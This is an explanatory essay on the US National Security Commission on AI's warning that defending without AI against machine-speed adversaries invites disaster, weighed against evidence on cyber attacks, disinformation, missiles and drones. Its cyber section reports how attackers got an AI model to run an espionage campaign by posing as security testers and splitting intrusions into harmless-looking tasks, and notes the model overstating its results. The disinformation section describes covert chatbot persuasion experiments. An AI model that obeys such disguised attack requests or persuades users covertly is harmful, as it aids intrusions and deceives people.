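# The National Security Commission on AI's warning that defending without AI against machine-speed adversaries invites disaster

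## What the Commission wrote and what it argued

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise lawmakers and the President on AI and national security. The Commission operated until October 2021. In its main product, the Final Report of March 2021, it warned that defending without AI against adversaries "operating at machine speeds" is an invitation to disaster. It also demanded that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies be "AI-ready" by 2025.

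Congress set the Commission's mandate in Section 1051 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, one of the yearly laws that set US military policy. According to NSCAI's *Preface* to the Final Report, Congress asked how the country should advance AI to meet its security and defence needs, and told the Commission to look at competitiveness, research funding, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use, among other things. Congress and the executive branch nominated 15 commissioners.

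Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Commission, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice chair. Four other members held senior posts at large technology companies, as VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* reported at the time. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientist and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud division. The other nine members were Steve Chien, Mignon Clyburn, Chris Darby, Kenneth Ford, José-Marie Griffiths, Gilman Louie, William Mark, Jason Matheny and Katharina McFarland.

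The commissioners unanimously approved the Final Report at an online public meeting on 1 March 2021, according to the Commission's announcement in Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The 756-page report has two parts. The warning belongs to the first, which deals with defending the country, while the second is about winning a technology competition against China.

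The commissioners meant to persuade. After the vote, Schmidt said that they now had to "sell this to the key decision makers in our country", according to The Debrief's *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds*. The warning was also a reason the Commission gave for a position it already held, which is not improper. Well before the warning, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* memorandum listed as a principle that adopting AI for defence was "an urgent national imperative".

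### Four versions of one sentence

The Commission released its drafts for public comment, so readers can compare the wording. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*, from January 2021, reads, "Defending against AI-capable adversaries without employing AI is an invitation to disaster." The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* adds "operating at machine speeds" after "adversaries" and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

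The next sentence also changed slightly. In January the Commission wrote that human operators would be unable to "defend against" cyber attacks, disinformation, drone swarms and missiles. In March it wrote that they would be unable to "keep up with or defend against" them. Both versions end with the condition "without the assistance of AI-enabled machines".

Both insertions refer to speed, and the first narrows the warning. The January wording covered any adversary that had AI, even an army that used it to plan supply convoys or translate intercepted messages. In March the adversary must also be acting at a pace that only machines can manage, which makes the sentence easier to defend.

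NSCAI had already raised speed before March, in the text around the January sentence, where it explained its fears at more length. It warned that AI would shrink the time for a decision "from minutes to seconds", enlarge the scale of attacks and strain the limits of human thinking. Even the best operator could not hold off several machines making "thousands of maneuvers per second", possibly at hypersonic speed (more than five times the speed of sound), while AI coordinated them across land, sea, air, space and computer networks. The Commission added that software, unlike people, can be everywhere at once.

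Those are the only figures near the warning, and they are weakly supported. The paragraph has no footnote, though the draft has well over a hundred, and the Commission did not tie either figure to a particular weapon or incident. "Thousands of maneuvers per second" makes sense for software probing a network but is harder to picture for a drone or a missile, which has to move its own mass through the air. The executive summary of the Final Report includes neither figure.

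In its January draft, the Commission tempered its alarm with advice about pace from the basketball coach John Wooden: "be quick, but don't hurry". It wrote that some AI systems were narrow and brittle, and that all of them needed rigorous testing. It warned that badly designed autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict, and that a hurried failure could make the public lose confidence in the technology. But it also warned that delay would leave a later generation to face a 21st-century adversary with 20th-century tools. In the executive summary, it addressed both concerns by writing that the country should adopt AI "quickly and responsibly".

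Work, the vice chair, gave a third version aloud at the meeting on 1 March, the day the commissioners approved the March wording. He said the country's main military rivals were "really all in" on military AI and that defending against AI-capable adversaries without AI was "an invitation for disaster". (The Debrief printed "advisories" where Work evidently said "adversaries".) He did not mention speed, and his version was roughly the January sentence.

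The fourth version is the broadest. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the Final Report, Schmidt and Work wrote that the country could not defend itself against AI-enabled threats "without ubiquitous AI capabilities and new warfighting paradigms". "Ubiquitous" AI is a much larger demand than "employing AI", which could mean using one good program in one air-defence unit.

### What "machine speed" means

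None of the passages that use the phrase "machine speed" puts a number on it, and NSCAI used it in several senses in the January draft. It complained about bureaucracy, saying that the government "still operates at human speed not machine speed". It wanted cyber defences to share information at machine speed. It also expected AI to send out intelligence at machine speed so that other computers could use it "in real time without manual intervention". The last use comes closest to a definition because it describes a process in which no person handles the intermediate steps.

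Military writers still use the phrase "machine speed" just as loosely. *Cyber C2* (2024), a paper on the command of operations in cyberspace, argues that the pace of computer networks makes "machine speed operations" necessary, but it too gives no figure for that speed. It concludes that decisions must be autonomous at least at the lowest levels of control.

"Machine speed" can fairly be taken to mean a pace too fast for a person to follow and answer step by step. That pace depends on the attack, and speed may not be the main problem with AI-enabled disinformation, one of the four attacks on the Commission's list. The Commission imagined a million messages, each written for one recipient. A person could read any one of them in good time, but there are too many to read them all.

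### What the warning does not claim

The Commission gave no date by which machine-speed attacks would arrive. The year 2025 was a separate target for the government's own preparations. Schmidt and Work set it for the Defense Department and the intelligence community, as Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported. VentureBeat wrote instead that the Commission wanted "the United States" to be AI-ready by then, which would include schools, hospitals and everyone else. The government could miss its target without suffering a disaster for years, or meet it and still lose to a faster attacker.

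The Commission wrote of "assistance" from AI and did not ask people to leave defense to machines. In *AI and Warfare*, its summary of the Final Report's third chapter, it expected many military uses of AI to "complement, rather than supplant" people and wanted a "human-centric approach" to remain the standard for the foreseeable future.

That assurance is in some tension with the talk of machine speed. If an attack moves too fast for anyone to answer step by step, the assisting machine has to take some of the steps alone. The Commission accepted this in its judgments on autonomous weapons, holding in the January draft that once a person has authorized an attack on a target, the later steps may run without further human action. "Assistance" could therefore describe anything from a program that sorts alarms for an analyst to an interceptor that fires by itself within limits a commander has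 set.

### The argument in steps

The Commission did not lay its reasoning out as premises and a conclusion. If one does it for them, the argument looks like this:

1. Adversaries will attack with AI, faster than people can respond.
2. People without AI cannot keep up with such attacks.
3. No other remedy is enough, whether hardened systems, rule-based automation, deterrence or agreed limits.
4. So the government must adopt AI quickly.

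The first step is largely a forecast. NSCAI conceded that AI-enabled attacks had so far been limited and called them "the tip of the iceberg". Work was more certain about part of it, telling the March meeting that AI would accelerate cyber attacks and disinformation and that the commissioners did not believe there was "any debate over this point". The second step is the sentence about human operators, and how well it holds depends on which of the four attacks it is applied to.

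The Commission doesn't state the third step. It goes straight from what people cannot do unaided to the need for AI, and the conclusion doesn't follow without something like that step. A town that can't bail water fast enough needs help, but the help could be pumps, a higher river wall, or an agreement with the people who run the dam upstream.

The Commission recognised that AI defences had limits and called for other measures as well. Its January draft said that "AI can't defend inherently vulnerable digital infrastructure". It urged Congress to keep carrying out the proposals of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, an earlier body on cyber defence, as the foundation for AI-enabled defences. It warned that AI might ultimately fail to detect faked video and audio, in which case the country would need ways to establish where a recording came from. It also wanted privacy law and the screening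 of foreign investment to keep data on Americans from adversaries.

In its Final Report, NSCAI proposed that Russia and China join the United States in pledging that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted talks with competitors on how AI might destabilize a crisis. But it rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, which it considered neither feasible nor in the country's interest at the time.

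So the commissioners probably held a milder form of step 3, in which the other remedies are necessary but not sufficient. That is much easier to believe, but it only supports giving AI some place in the country's defences. It leaves open how large a place, and whether the next dollar would do more good spent on a machine-learning system or on replacing old equipment that is easy to break into.

A defender of the Commission could find support for the milder form in its own writing. Deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, so it works poorly against attackers whom a government cannot find or frighten, and the Commission expected cheap AI tools to reach terrorists and criminals. Hardening had a poor record too. In its January draft, the Commission wrote that US defences had failed against "even more elementary cyber challenges" and that weaknesses stayed open in outdated infrastructure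 and medical devices. But the Commission raised these points to show how exposed the country was, and did not weigh one remedy against another.

It is hard to say whether a defence that relies on rule-based automation counts as "employing AI". Such automation directly addresses the problem of speed, because a machine that follows rules its programmers wrote in advance can react in a fraction of a second without learning anything from data. The Commission itself observed that the US military had used autonomous systems for decades.

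The warning's meaning depends on how AI is defined, and the January draft allows a very wide definition. In a footnote, the Commission quoted the act that created it, which defines AI to include both systems that learn from data and any artificial system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". Elsewhere, the Commission placed programs built on handcrafted human knowledge in the "first wave" of AI. By these standards, some older missile defences may already count as AI. The warning then becomes hard to dispute, since it amounts to the claim that defending against fast machines requires fast machines. It also loses most of its urgency, because the military would have been acting on it for decades.

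If "AI" instead means systems that learn, the newer technology whose slow adoption the Commission was complaining about, the warning is a bold one and needs a reason to think that programmed rules will no longer be enough. The Commission came close to giving one. It wrote that older computers could work only within rules that people had set, while newer ones would make choices "at a volume and speed never before possible". An attack that changes its form faster than engineers can rewrite the rules would be a problem for a rule-based defence. But this argument is more about novelty than speed, and the Commission did not compare the two kinds of machine against the same attack.

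If all four steps hold, the government should use AI to defend against fast attacks that use AI. The Commission asked for far more. In the executive summary, it called on the armed forces to speed up the adoption of AI "across their missions" and on the intelligence agencies to use it in all aspects of their work. Its January list of military uses begins with finance, budgeting, contracting, travel and human resources. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI* reduced the message to a choice between fielding AI quickly and risking defeat in the next big war, which blurs the narrow claim and the broad one together.

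The warning about machine-speed attacks is a reason to buy AI for air defence and network monitoring, but it does not support the rest of the Commission's programme, such as automating the Pentagon's travel claims. The Commission had other arguments for the wider programme. It expected savings from automated paperwork, and it thought machine analysis might connect scattered clues before the next attack on the country. It also held that the military rewards of a new technology have historically gone to those who adopted it best rather than to the best technologists. Any of these arguments may be right, but each needs its own evidence.

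## Can people defend without AI against cyber attacks, disinformation, drones and missiles?

The Commission had little evidence in 2021 that AI-enabled attacks were beating human defenders. As evidence that hackers already had AI-enabled tools, its January draft cited a security company's threat report, the proceedings of a workshop, a program on the code-sharing site GitHub and a Georgetown University study subtitled *Hype and Reality*. For its claim that Russia was testing autonomous systems in Syria, the draft cited an article about the deficiencies of an unmanned mini-tank. Its best example from a real war was Azerbaijan's use of Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to hit) against Armenia in 2020. None of these examples, as the Commission described them, shows defenders losing because an attack was too fast for them.

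A forecast can be right even when the evidence for it is thin. Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (November 2025) that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority. This didn't reassure them, because a rival would keep such a breakthrough secret. But there is now much public evidence on the four kinds of attack the Commission named.

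### Cyber attacks

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that closely resembled what the Commission had imagined. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model against about 30 targets, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

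The human operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software then split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude scanned networks, wrote code to exploit the flaws it found, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At its peak, it made thousands of requests, several per second.

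No person could follow that step by step, so it meets any reasonable definition of machine speed. The attack as a whole was much slower. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the next stage. Stealing a database took the AI two to six hours. A defender can therefore stop such an attack without answering each request as it arrives, but has to notice the intruder within a few hours and shut it out, which many organisations fail to do even against human attackers.

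The AI also made mistakes that slowed its operators down, because they had to check its results. It reported having passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but better models may remove it.

Anthropic caught the campaign because it went on long enough to trigger detection. The company spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data, which supports the Commission's warning. But they also had an advantage that most defenders lack, because the attackers were running their tool on Anthropic's service. Spies who ran a downloadable model on their own computers would have no supplier watching them. Anthropic also sells Claude for cyber defence, and outsiders can't inspect its records of the case.

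The bigger change in 2026 was in the search for the flaws that make break-ins possible. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, Anthropic wrote that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in about a month. They used Claude Mythos Preview, a model not then released to the public. Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, code that anyone may read and reuse, and the maintainers had patched 75 (14 percent). A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

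The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Some of the gap has an innocent explanation, because Anthropic did its count early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw. Reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, had also checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated serious in open-source code. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

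AI can also write the patches. Anthropic reported that companies using one of its public models on their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to go through volunteers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a system that validated 948 flaws in the Linux operating system and wrote patches for them in a single run. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. OpenAI wrote that the maintainers were patching quickly.

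Once the maintainers have accepted a patch, everyone who uses the software still has to install it. Website operators around the world had to do so quickly after 21 October 2026, when researchers announced two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Calif found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and another company, Wiz, found both independently. A coalition then spent two months preparing the fixes before the announcement.

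Attackers moved faster than that. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dated the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the count reached hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by the next day.

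Yet at that point German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any attempt succeed. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said its planners had expected the attackers to be much quicker. The defenders were partly lucky, since a researcher at the startup Tolmo said his team had built a working attack in under a day. After five days, the security company CrowdSec had counted 1,187 internet addresses trying to exploit the flaws, but it saw no mass exploitation and knew of no public attack code that worked reliably on an ordinary PHP setup (*PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026). Some attacks eventually succeeded, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

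Much of the defence in those days was ordinary. CrowdSec had a "virtual patch", a filter that blocks dangerous requests, running almost four hours before PHP released its fix. The FBI advised operators who couldn't update at once to take their websites offline, according to ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026), and Japan's government took parts of some of its sites offline. Unplugging a server works however fast the attack is, but it also denies the service to everyone who needs it.

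Rushed patching can itself cause outages. On 17 November a network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went down. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the PHP patching and said that some systems did "not come back up" afterwards. The agency itself referred to scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration also had outages that month, but the government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link between them or of a cyber attack. The evidence that patching was a cause is therefore mainly one official's account of one outage. That account is believable, though, and testing a patch properly before installing it takes time that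 a fast attacker may not allow.

### Disinformation

With disinformation, speed matters less than whether AI can change minds, and how many people it can reach.

AI can change minds in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that the effect depends heavily on how the AI tries to persuade. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly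 tried to persuade people.

The covert version is closer to what a hostile government would want, and it had little effect. One experiment on one policy isn't conclusive, and even a one-point effect could decide a close election if it held across the whole electorate. Still, the large effect came from a conversation, and a foreign propagandist would first have to get people to take part in one.

Real campaigns have had mixed results. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, with local staff who apparently didn't know who they worked for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented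 seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

The more successful parts of these campaigns used methods familiar to propagandists in the 1970s. Front organisations and forged documents take time to prepare, and their targets have time to respond. Editors can check who a new contributor is, and a ministry can deny a forgery. AI may well help defenders find networks of fake accounts among millions of posts. But in the executive summary of its Final Report, NSCAI asked for a government task force and a 24-hour operations centre to counter disinformation, and didn't offer an AI system as the main answer.

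### Missiles

With missiles the shortage of time is real, and easy to calculate. Take a ship with its radar 20 metres above the water, and a missile flying towards it at a height of 5 metres. (The numbers are only an illustration.) The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it comes over the radar horizon. The distance to that horizon in kilometres is about 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres, where the factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves around the Earth:

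4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24) ≈ 28 km

At Mach 0.9, or about 306 metres per second, the missile covers that distance in 90 seconds. At Mach 2, it takes about 40 seconds. The crew has less time than this, because the radar must first distinguish the missile from reflections off the waves, and an interceptor needs time to reach it. A gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres would have about five seconds to hit the slower missile and about two to hit the faster one.

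An officer can say yes or no in ninety seconds, but nobody can aim a gun by hand at a target moving as fast as a missile. Navies automated the job long before modern AI. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since around 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Aegis, the Navy's larger air-defence system, also has an automatic mode. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, pointed out in a 2026 paper that weapons like these have selected and engaged targets for decades without a person pulling the trigger on each shot. Quoting the journalist Sydney Freedberg, ARI described the software in Aegis and in the Army's Patriot system as simple "IF-THEN" code, which is a form of rule-based automation.

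In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship carried a Phalanx, an automated gun that shoots down missiles, but the crew had left it on standby. The *Stark* needed an automated defense, as the Commission's argument would suggest, but the Phalanx could have provided one without machine learning.

Defenders can also get more time by raising the radar. If the radar in the example sits on an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the horizon moves out to about 235 kilometres. The slower missile then takes almost 13 minutes to arrive, and the faster one almost 6.

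People have died because operators trusted automated defenses. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times the system had mistaken the plane for a missile. British investigators found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Such reliance makes sense in a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced only a few missiles and many friendly planes.

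But human decisions can also be wrong. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the plane climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them.

AI that learns from data might do better than if-then programs, for example at telling warheads from decoys or predicting the path of a missile that keeps changing course. ARI worried that it might do worse. Engineers can trace why an if-then program fired, but a trained system can make errors with high confidence in conditions unlike those it learned from, and nobody may notice in time. The group wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but it would exempt defensive systems that can't wait that long.

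### Drones

Ukraine has had more practice against massed drones than any other country. Its air force counted 810 drones and 13 missiles in Russia's attack on the night of 7 September 2025. It reported shooting down or jamming 747 of the drones, or 92 percent, but only 4 of the missiles. Governments at war have reasons to exaggerate how well their defences work, so the 92 percent figure may be too high.

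Most of the drones in that attack were not working together, unlike those in the Commission's drone swarm. The Shahed, the main type that Russia uses for such raids, generally flies to coordinates entered before launch. At roughly 180 kilometres an hour, it needs more than nine minutes to cover the 28 kilometres that the missile in the example covers in 90 seconds. People can therefore do a lot to stop it. Ukrainian crews have shot Shaheds down with machine guns mounted on pickup trucks and with the Gepard, a German radar-guided gun from the 1970s. They have also jammed the drones' satellite navigation, and pilots on the ground have steered small interceptor drones into them. The harder problem is having enough crews and ammunition every night.

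Closer to the front, AI has so far mostly helped the attacker. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio, and jamming can cut the connection just before it hits. Some units replace the radio link with a long optical fibre that trails behind the drone. Others use software that locks on to the target and flies the last stretch without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar, in a March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that this kind of autonomy raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. ARI, which is otherwise wary of autonomous weapons, considered the loss of communications the strongest military case for them.

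Drones that coordinate with one another were still rare in 2025. In September of that year, The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units were using software from a company called Swarmer to let small groups of drones decide among themselves when to strike. One unit usually flew three drones this way, and others had flown as many as eight. This is a step towards a swarm, but eight drones are far too few to overwhelm an air defence.

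A swarm of several hundred drones that needed no radio link would be harder to stop without AI. Jamming pilots' signals would not stop it, and gunners would have to choose among many targets at once. Rule-based automation could help them choose, but a small drone looks a lot like a bird on radar, and trained systems tend to be better than handwritten rules at telling them apart. Ukraine has begun trying gun turrets with AI-aided aiming against drones.

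### Where the claim holds

The Commission's warning holds best for cyber attacks. A government that refuses to search its own software with AI will let its enemies find the flaws first, for about the price of a used laptop per flaw. But speed of response is only part of the problem. The slowest step in the defence is now checking, testing and installing the fixes, and more funding for the people who do this work may well help more than another tool for finding flaws.

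People have needed machines to defend against missiles for more than 40 years. Rule-based automation has met much of that need, so missile defence is a weak argument for hurrying to adopt AI that learns, unless such AI proves better against decoys and manoeuvring missiles.

The commission's warning was still premature for drones in 2025, when guns, jammers and human pilots were stopping most long-range drones. It will probably come true if large swarms that need no radio link appear. Air defences take years to build, so it would be unwise to wait for the first such attack before starting.

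Of the four threats, disinformation gives the Commission's warning the weakest support. AI can help defenders look through many messages, but the campaigns that OpenAI exposed did not succeed by being too fast for people, so a faster machine would have done little against them.

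## The warning in the debate over an arms race and a ban on autonomous weapons

A country that fears machines too fast for its people can build fast machines of its own or seek an agreement that no one will use them. In Chapter 4 of its Final Report, the Commission considered such agreements and rejected the most sweeping one, a global ban on autonomous weapon systems (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action). The chapter is the closest the Commission came to defending the unstated step in its argument, that no remedy other than AI would be enough.

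### The case against a ban

The Commission gave four judgments in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*:

1. Autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if their makers design and test them properly and a human commander or operator authorizes their use.
2. The Defense Department's existing procedures can ensure that American autonomous weapons are safe, reliable and lawful.
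3. There is little evidence that US competitors have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The Commission does not support a global ban.

The first judgment reflected NSCAI's hope that better target recognition would save civilians. NSCAI cited a study of Afghanistan in which mistaken identity accounted for about half of the incidents where US forces harmed civilians. It opposed making a person approve every step of an attack, because commanders might then go back to unguided weapons that kill more bystanders. But it wanted people to renew their authorization more often for a weapon left running in a city than for one underwater or in space. It based the second judgment mainly on a 2012 Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon when development begins and again before troops receive it.

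One of the Commission's three reasons for opposing a ban was the difficulty of defining autonomous weapons. States had discussed them at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, and the Commission doubted that anyone could write one that was clear and still excluded existing American weapons. The concern about existing weapons matters more than the one about clarity. The United States and the Red Cross already understand the term in much the same way, according to a March 2021 article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Their shared meaning also covers ship defences in automatic mode, so a ban would need an exception for them.

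A ban would be hard to verify because nobody can tell by looking at a drone whether a pilot or a program will choose its target. Inspectors would have to read the weapon's code at short notice, and the Commission expected states to refuse because this would expose military secrets. Even a state that let inspectors in could install different software after they left.

The Commission also thought that Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would restrain only the countries that obey the law. To show that the two countries were reckless, it cited Russia's use in Syria of ground vehicles that performed poorly, and the Blowfish A3, a drone whose Chinese manufacturer advertised it for autonomous strikes. But using or selling a weapon that no treaty forbids doesn't show that a country would break a treaty, so the Commission's argument is mostly a forecast, though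 not an unreasonable one.

The Commission was open to narrower agreements on particular technologies once states could verify compliance. It asked the government to work on verification, for example by designing weapons that keep a tamper-proof record of their actions, which foreign inspectors could spot-check.

### Can the government hurry and be careful?

In Chapter 4, the Commission made two admissions that are in tension with its warning. It wrote that if success in battle comes to depend on AI, states may feel pressure to field "new and untested systems and algorithms" and to prefer designs that react too fast for people to oversee. It also expected AI to speed up war as a whole, which would leave less time to de-escalate a conflict.

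The Commission dealt with this by attributing most of the danger to other countries. In its view, Russia and China would probably cut corners on testing, while the United States would not. If so, the two positions are reasonably consistent, because the United States can adopt AI quickly, test it thoroughly and press its rivals to test theirs too.

American testing solves only part of the problem. The Commission itself named untested interactions between opposing systems as a possible cause of escalation, and no laboratory can test these properly because each side hides its software from the other. Having less time to de-escalate is also dangerous, even if every machine works as intended. And a government warned that defending without AI invites disaster will feel the same pressure to hurry that the Commission described.

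The warning and the admissions are easiest to reconcile for weapons that only shoot down incoming threats. An interceptor that destroys a missile does not give the enemy a new attack to answer, although it can still hit a friendly aircraft by mistake. Chapter 4 also covers weapons that attack, and when either side makes those faster, the other has less time to think.

### The security dilemma

Suppose officers in two neighbouring states each take half an hour to check a missile alarm before they respond. State A wants only to be safe, and automates its launchers so they can fire within a minute. State B can't read A's intentions and sees that A could now strike before B's officers finish checking, so it automates too. Neither state wanted a war, but each now has one minute instead of thirty to discover a false alarm.

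This is a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another state feel threatened and arm itself in response. It can lead to inadvertent escalation, where a conflict grows more violent although neither side intended it to.

Whether promises could stop the two states from automating depends on what each of them wants most. In a prisoner's dilemma, the outcomes for one state, scored from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), are automating alone (4), mutual restraint (3), mutual automation (2) and restraint alone (1). The state does better by automating whatever its neighbour does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1), so a promise that nobody can check is worth very little. In an assurance game, the top two scores are swapped, so mutual restraint scores 4 and automating alone scores 3. The state then gains from automating only if its neighbour also automates, and a believable promise may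 be enough to stop both.

The Commission needed to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, but did not. It called the situation "a classic prisoner's dilemma", though its reasoning sounds more like an assurance game. It thought its proposed pledge of human control over nuclear weapons could help even though nobody could verify it, because countries confident of each other's restraint would have less reason to build risky launch systems.

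That explanation is plausible for nuclear weapons, since few leaders would want a machine to decide whether to use them unless they feared being too slow. For autonomous weapons in general, the Commission rejected a ban partly because compliance could not be verified. This makes sense if a state would gain by cheating. It might, because a drone that can finish its attack after losing its radio link is useful whatever the other side has. But the Commission did not explain why unverifiable promises would work for nuclear weapons and not for autonomous weapons in general.

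Schmidt, the Commission's chairman, later used similar reasoning against a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, argues that if a state made a dash for superintelligence, its rivals would fear for their survival and sabotage the project, by cyber attack or even by bombing data centres. The paper therefore opposes a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, though it still calls for the United States to compete in drones and AI chips. Superintelligence is a different subject from the weapons in Chapter 4, but the danger is the same as in the example, where a bid for safety through superiority provokes an attack.

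### Cold War language and business interests

Some critics thought the Commission was itself encouraging an arms race. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, saw "a distinct Cold War character" in the January draft because it treated AI as decisive in future wars. After the Final Report came out in March 2021, The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* accused the commissioners of reviving the old claim of a weapons "gap", with China in place of the Soviet Union and AI in place of bombers and missiles. The comparison is damaging because the "missile gap" of the late 1950s turned out to favour America.

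The two criticisms may not be independent. The articles make much the same case, and the Arms Control Association (2021), which publishes Klare's magazine *Arms Control Today*, lists The Nation's article among its media citations.

The Commission wrote that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. That claim could be true even if it resembles Cold War rhetoric, and rebutting it would require evidence about Chinese AI, which neither article gives. The Nation also exaggerated some of the consequences. It predicted that universities would force out scholars with the slightest connection to China. But by its own account, the Commission opposed cutting all scientific ties and wanted stricter visa checks for researchers from institutions linked to the Chinese military.

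The Nation made a stronger argument about cost, since money spent on military AI cannot go to medical research or climate policy. According to VentureBeat, the Commission described $40 billion for AI research and development as a "modest down payment" and expected federal spending on AI to reach hundreds of billions in coming years.

Some of that money could go to companies that commissioners worked for. Jack Poulson, who had resigned from Google over its plans for a censored search engine in China, told Salon (2021) that the profit motive was deeply entrenched in the Final Report. He said this was no surprise from a commission "packed with tech billionaires". Most of its 15 members were not tech billionaires. In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. It found no sign that he had broken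 ethics rules, and his spokeswoman said he had complied with them.

Nobody voted against the Final Report, but there were two abstentions, on Chapters 2 and 11. Those chapters cover the Pentagon's digital foundations and AI research, and both call for more government spending on computing, which several commissioners' companies sell. A commissioner who abstained may still have helped draft the chapter. These commercial interests don't make the warning false, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell AI.

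### What happened in RAND's wargame

RAND, a non-profit research institute that often works for the Pentagon, studied the danger of machine speed before the Commission's Final Report came out. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues published the study as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Their wargame was set in an East Asia dominated by China, with the United States, Japan and South Korea trying to balance against it. Every side had AI and autonomous systems. Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the purpose was to find out whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

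The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, recounted the game. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyber attack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI command system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. American and Japanese warships then held exercises with their missile defences on full automatic, and China only watched.

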